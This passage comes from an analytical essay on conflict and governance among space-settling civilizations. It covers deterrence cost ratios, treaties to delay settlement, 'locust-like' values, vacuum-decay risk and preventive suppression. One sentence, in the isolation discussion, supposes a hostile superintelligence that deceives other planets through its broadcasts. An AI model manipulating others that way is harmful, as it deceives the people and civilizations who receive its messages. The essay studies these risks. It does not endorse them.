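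The other eight parties gain nothing from B's restraint, because A takes everything B leaves. B could instead settle 50 systems, keep 10 and hold the rest in trust until the others arrive. B would still end up with 10, but A would get 50 instead of 90 and each of the other parties would get five. Strong defense would help B protect the systems in the meantime. However, the others would have to trust B to hand them over, and to A, B would look like any other rival racing for territory.

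If taking more than a fair share counts as aggression, B may also be able to use force against A. A would be taking what belongs to others, and a version of the principle that permits defending third parties would let B stop A's ships. A would probably say that it was peacefully settling empty space and that B attacked first. Unless they agree beforehand on what a fair share is, each could sincerely accuse the other of aggression.

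### Delaying or dividing settlement

An agreement made before the race starts could spare B the choice between joining it and falling behind. According to the Prindle Institute (2024), one benefit of a ban on national claims is that countries with no territory in space have less need for weapons to defend it. Past attempts at stricter rules have struggled. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that the biggest space powers stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which set fairly demanding rules on natural resources.

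MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale space settlement by banning the use of certain resources, requiring multilateral approval, or adopting looser agreements and norms. The rules could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A century's delay would waste little, since it is only a hundred-millionth of 10 billion years. But governments rarely discuss such proposals seriously, because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. By the time they change their minds, they may have only a few years to negotiate.

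An agreement to delay also rewards whoever breaks it. If industry in space doubles every year, a party that starts three years early has eight times as much as its rivals when they begin. MacAskill hopes that countries can sustain such agreements by cooperating for as long as the others do. This could work for limits on power stations, where a country that finds its rival cheating can respond the next year. It would work much less well for interstellar probes, because a single successful launch could decide who gets the resources before anyone responded.

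Rules for distant stars may be easier to agree on than rules for nearby asteroids. MacAskill proposes adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and he thinks it might meet little resistance. 80,000 Hours explains that governments care little about gains in the far future, so they can make generous offers about them while giving up almost nothing they value. That indifference could also make the promises fragile, since governments would have much more reason to break them once the stars came within reach.

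Dividing the resources in advance raises the question of who should get a share. MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people should count, and what to do about people who don't want distant star systems, but he has no firm answers. 80,000 Hours warns that nobody would have much reason to collect resources if everyone had to share everything, and suggests sharing only very large windfalls. For materials near Earth, Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* compares rules based on deep-sea mining with a system of mining rights for states, modeled on the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ternier leans toward the deep-sea model.

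B could be at a disadvantage negotiating any of this. In *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, Francois and Polanco (2026) argue that governments subsidize research that makes their companies more capable of conflict in space because a government with more dangerous companies can push for a better deal in a treaty that outlaws such conflict. Governments do this even though they are legally liable for the damage. If others know that B will never attack, B has less of this leverage. Treaties between governments may also fail to control private companies. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space companies with the European East India Companies and argues that firms on a frontier can gain concentrated power and exploit unclear laws.

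Early rules could also be bad, and countries might be unable to change them later. MacAskill therefore favors laws that expire unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later. But an expiry date can't undo a settlement that already exists. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so people could still change their course. This could work for nearby stars, but a message to a probe in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive.

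## Attackers who do not need to profit

In the small model, deterrence works because A stops attacking once a war would use up more than it yields. Treaties on settling space similarly depend on each party expecting to gain by signing. An agent that likes fighting, or wants its neighbor dead whatever the losses, may not respond to deterrence or treaties.

### Locust-like values

Carlsmith imagines an agent with locust-like values reaching a new galaxy and burning the whole thing to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't do this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

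A 1% gain in speed can matter. At 0.9c, settlers take about 1.11 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Settlers who go 1% faster arrive 11 million years earlier, probably soon enough to occupy the whole galaxy first. The locust wins this race without attacking anyone. B falls behind because it wants to keep its galaxies and use them, not because it refuses to attack. B's twin, which is willing to attack but otherwise wants the same things, would fall behind too.

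Ordinary rivals can both gain from a treaty that limits their arms, but a locust that loves weapons for their own sake gains nothing from one, so B has to keep paying for its arms. B's good faith has no effect on what the locust does, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with one to cooperating with a leopard, or with a program that always betrays its partner.

Some bargains might still be possible. A locust that would gain five stars from a war should prefer a gift of ten, unless it enjoys the war enough to make up the difference. But the gift would also make it stronger.

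Carlsmith admitted in answer to a question that the example is "a little cheat-sy", since he could give the agent any values and chose one that likes exactly what everyone else hopes to agree to avoid. Real competition might never produce such an agent, but he thinks competition pushes in that direction, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may outcompete those that treat it only as a means. An audience member pointed out that the first such agents would be only partly locust-like. They would still mind some of their losses, so threats and treaties would have some effect on them.

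### Attackers that ignore their losses

If A doesn't care what a war costs, B has to make conquest unaffordable, because making it unprofitable is no longer enough. In the small model, an attacker with W units of wealth runs out of money before it wins if B spends at least

d = W / g.

The table compares this with the spending that deters an attacker who wants a profit, again with s = 0.5.

| Cost ratio (g) | Deterring an attacker that wants a profit | Stopping an equally rich attacker that will spend everything | Stopping one that is ten times richer |
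|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 10% | All of B's wealth |
| 3 | 14% | 33% | Impossible |
| 1 | 33% | All of B's wealth | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 50% | Impossible | Impossible |

At g = 70, B can stop an equally rich fanatic with 1.4% of its wealth, so it hardly matters whether attackers care about profit, but at g = 3 it matters a great deal. People who claim that defense has the advantage often don't say how large the advantage is, and a small one protects B much less against fanatics than against thieves.

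Strong defense also depletes fanatics' resources. At g = 70, conquering a neighbor that spends 1% of its wealth on defense uses 0.7 units and yields about 0.5. An attacker that starts with 1 unit can do this twice, which leaves it with 0.59 units, too little for a third war. A locust that wants long-run growth wouldn't start these wars, because they would shrink it, but one that likes burning resources might, since it would count the spending as a benefit.

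Being willing to strike first would not help much here either. If the fanatic also spends 1% of its wealth on defense, B's twin would need 0.7 units to conquer the fanatic, about fifty times what it takes to hold the fanatic off. These results depend on g being very high, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be confident it is.

Wiblin argues that wars between galaxies would be irrational unless the attacker is ideological and values the other civilization's destruction for its own sake. Even then, he says, the war would be visible across the observable universe, so other civilizations might intervene. But a civilization 10 million light-years away would see the first shots 10 million years late, and its projectiles, at 0.9c, would take another 11 million years to arrive. The prospect of intervention might still deter an attacker that plans that far ahead, and Wiblin expects the war itself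 to last millions of years. He adds that an attacker that only wants its rival to stop doing something could probably achieve that with fewer resources through negotiation or trade. Neither would satisfy an attacker that objects to its rival's existence.

### Taking and destroying

An attacker that wants only to destroy doesn't care how much of the prize survives. Scattering habitats, as Millidge describes, protects them from such an attacker because it makes them hard to find and hit. It would not protect them from a weapon that destroys everything in every direction, because the attacker would not need to aim it.

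The main candidate is vacuum decay. In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. There may be a lower valley farther out, which would make our vacuum a "false" one. If one region of space dropped into the lower state, the change would spread as a bubble at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

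*Destroying the universe*, an essay by a physics writer, compares vacuum decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Forming a bubble's surface takes energy, while filling its volume releases it. A small bubble has a lot of surface for its volume, so it collapses, but a bubble above a critical size keeps growing. Nobody could dodge a bubble of true vacuum, because its wall would arrive almost as soon as the light that gave warning of it.

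In the discussion under Carlsmith's talk, one commenter warned that agents with few resources might be able to destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay unless someone policed them everywhere. Another thought it contradictory to believe in vacuum decay and also expect defense to dominate in space. The commenter who had given defense dominance an 80% chance replied that the estimate used a narrower definition, which excludes vacuum decay because it gives nobody any resources.

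Both commenters can be right, since it may be that no one can profit by invading B's galaxy but anyone can destroy it. The narrower definition is the useful one for judging whether A gains on B by being willing to attack, because A gains nothing from a bubble that destroys them both. But B can't use that definition to judge whether it will survive. In one odd case, an agent could also benefit from destruction. If it wants to use its resources quickly, it could trigger decay at the center of its own territory. The outer parts would then last only a short time, so rivals with slower plans would have less reason to fight over them.

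### Whether anyone could trigger it

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 20 physicists how likely this is. On average they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is false. If it is, they gave an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. The second average hides a sharp split, with eleven answers of zero and five of 90% or more. (Those five answers, plus one of 50% and one of 10%, imply an average of at least 25%, so the published figure looks too low.)

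Some of the physicists who answered zero argued that the hot early universe, or billions of years of natural collisions, would already have triggered the decay. *Destroying the universe* treats this as weak evidence about what a galactic civilization could do. We have direct evidence of the early universe's heat only up to tens of billions of degrees, far below the energies that matter here, and a precise collision of many particles at once has never occurred naturally. Physicists at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything the laws of physics allow. This is also unconvincing, because those laws allow a black hole of 10^100 kg, but nobody could build one when the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg.

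The essay's own estimate is about 25%, combining a 10% chance through the Higgs field with a 16% chance through unknown effects of quantum gravity. A large enough Higgs bubble would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but it would also take many Higgs particles in one exactly coordinated state, which no known method comes close to producing. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed 40%. These numbers are personal judgments about physics that nobody yet understands, and the survey is small. Stone and colleagues wrote to 105 researchers, and some declined because they feared the press would use the results to cause alarm about existing particle colliders.

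### Dangers that grow with the number of settlers

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists vacuum decay among several dangers that could destroy a civilization however far it has spread. Jordan Stone, who also led the survey, accepts that settling other planets protects people from nuclear war and asteroid impacts. But he argues that it does not protect them from things that spread or copy themselves, such as hostile self-replicating machines or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact.

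Settlement also creates more agents who could start such a disaster. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries of this risk every century. If each system had a one in a trillion chance per century of destroying everything, the chance for the whole galaxy would be about 10% per century and 63% per thousand years. Stone thinks the most likely culprit would be someone trying to end enormous suffering. Such a person might accept dying with everyone else, so the threat of retaliation would not deter them.

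In 2025 Stone concluded that attack would eventually have the advantage between star systems. He argued that countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. By 2026 he expected physics to favor defense, although he still put the chance that galaxy-wide dangers are real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

A commenter on the 2025 essay objected that most of the listed dangers either have a defense or depend on doubtful physics. The objection seems right about self-replicating machines, which an established civilization could watch for and destroy before they built up much industry. Vacuum decay remains the hardest case.

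Another commenter argued that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would put some settlements permanently out of reach of any disaster, even if most were lost. *Destroying the universe* includes a model that can be used to test this. Settlers spread at the speed of light, and each galaxy has some chance of triggering decay as soon as they arrive. If there are ten triggers on average in the region settlers can ever reach, about 64% of galaxies survive. With 100 triggers, 12% survive, and with 1,000, about 1% do. Most survivors are at the frontier, where the bubbles of decay never catch up. Slower settlers do far worse. If a galaxy needs a million years to build a trigger, the model implies that settlers have to travel at more than about 99.99% of the speed of light to stay ahead. When there are many triggers, almost none of those below that speed survive.

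Isolation might be enough to protect against dangers that travel as messages. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers a hostile superintelligence that tricks other planets through its broadcasts. Some civilizations might cut themselves off, and if there were enough settlements, the future would still be large even if only a minority survived.

The calculation also assumes that star systems behave independently. Stone notes that if they all ran the same program, they would all act much alike, so the risk would be close to either zero or certainty. He also thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilizations agreed on what is right, or at least on not running such risks. Disaster is therefore close to inevitable only if many independent agents keep the ability to cause it and the chance that each does so doesn't keep falling.

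### Suppressing agents that have attacked no one

A bubble of true vacuum would kill A along with B, so the danger doesn't by itself put B at a disadvantage to its rivals. B's promise matters only if safety requires preventive suppression, which means using force against an agent that hasn't attacked anyone and isn't about to.

Suppose ten holders have 1 unit each, and one of them, C, is running an experiment with a 30% chance of destroying everything. Shutting C down by force would take 0.2 units. If B is the only other holder able to do it, B can expect 0.7 units by keeping its promise, while its twin would act and have 0.8, so restraint leaves B 0.1 units worse off. But if A can also act, it has the same reason to. If A does, B keeps its whole unit and is better off than A, unless A also takes C's wealth or uses its new position to control everyone else. If every holder had made B's promise,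 nobody would act and all of them would expect 0.7.

The example assumes that everyone knows C is dangerous. With 100 billion systems and the one in a trillion risk from earlier, there would be about one real attempt every thousand years. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless system in a million each century would flag about a million harmless systems for every real attempt. Attacking all of them would be aggression on an enormous scale, and any system expecting to be next would have a reason to strike first.

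Missing a few real attempts would also be disastrous. Monitoring that stopped 99% of them would cut the risk to about 0.1% per century, but the chance of disaster over 100,000 years would still be 63%.

Carlsmith accepts that the best futures would probably need substantial control over competition, at least to hold back locust-like values. Possible measures include a ban on creating agents with such values and enforced limits on settlement, population growth, new technology and arms. He finds these measures frightening, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controller would need great foresight, and would have to keep its own values from drifting without ending all growth and learning. The controller might also turn out much worse than its supporters expected.

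Stone's requirements show how much power this could involve. His governance system would have to travel ahead of the settlers or with them, know every route to disaster, watch all relevant activity, be able to stop anyone, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. He says it has "very authoritarian vibes" and that some of the requirements basically describe God. If the system's values went wrong, B would have no defense against it.

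The earlier estimate was that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. If locusts were the only concern, a controller with more than roughly a one in five chance of ruining everything would therefore be worse than no controller. Vacuum decay strengthens the case for control because it could destroy everything even where defense is strong. *Destroying the universe* concludes that if anyone could trigger it, leaving settlement completely unregulated would be unwise.

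Control at home might also leave a civilization too weak to face aliens who had never limited themselves. Carlsmith agrees that such a civilization would probably lose to them, though he guesses that none are close enough to meet.

### Rules that settlers accept in advance

B could avoid aggression by enforcing only rules that others had accepted. Settlers could agree to limits and inspections before they left, and B could then enforce those terms without breaking its promise. The best time to make such agreements is before any locusts exist, because a locust would refuse. The agents who might create one have reason to agree not to, because most of them would lose what they care about if locusts took over. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing every kind of value except locust-like ones. Carlsmith replied that this would help if the range of dangerous values turned out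 to be narrow.

One of several ways Stone considers to enforce such rules is to cap each civilization's resources below what it would need to cause a disaster, with a single enforcer holding more than anyone else. The enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. A cap would also work less well against methods that need fewer resources. Based on the figures in *Destroying the universe*, making tiny black holes to trigger decay would probably take engineering on the scale of a galaxy. The accelerator for the Higgs method would be about 25 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Moon, which a single star system has the resources to build.

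Civilizations could also act together against any member that exceeds the cap. This avoids creating a single ruler, but a few members could ignore the cap and pool their resources. Stone also discusses lighter monitoring, built into every civilization's infrastructure, that would delete whatever is irrelevant and alert others to dangerous construction. He thinks it could give warning long before anyone finished building the equipment. Such monitoring suits B best because the monitor attacks nobody, although someone might still have to respond to the alert.

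None of these arrangements would bind a civilization that never agreed to them, and people born on a distant settlement might not accept a promise their ancestors made. If such a group started building a trigger, B could refuse to trade with it and try to persuade it to stop. Whether B could use force would depend on the wording of its promise. Walzer's test for striking first requires an intent to harm, so it might cover a group that meant to destroy everyone, but it wouldn't cover a careless experimenter.

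B could adopt a broader principle that treats creating a grave risk to others as an attack. A could then use that principle against B by claiming that B's defensive lasers endanger B's neighbors. It would be harder for A to make that claim under a treaty that named particular devices, such as accelerators above a certain length, than under one that banned anything dangerous.
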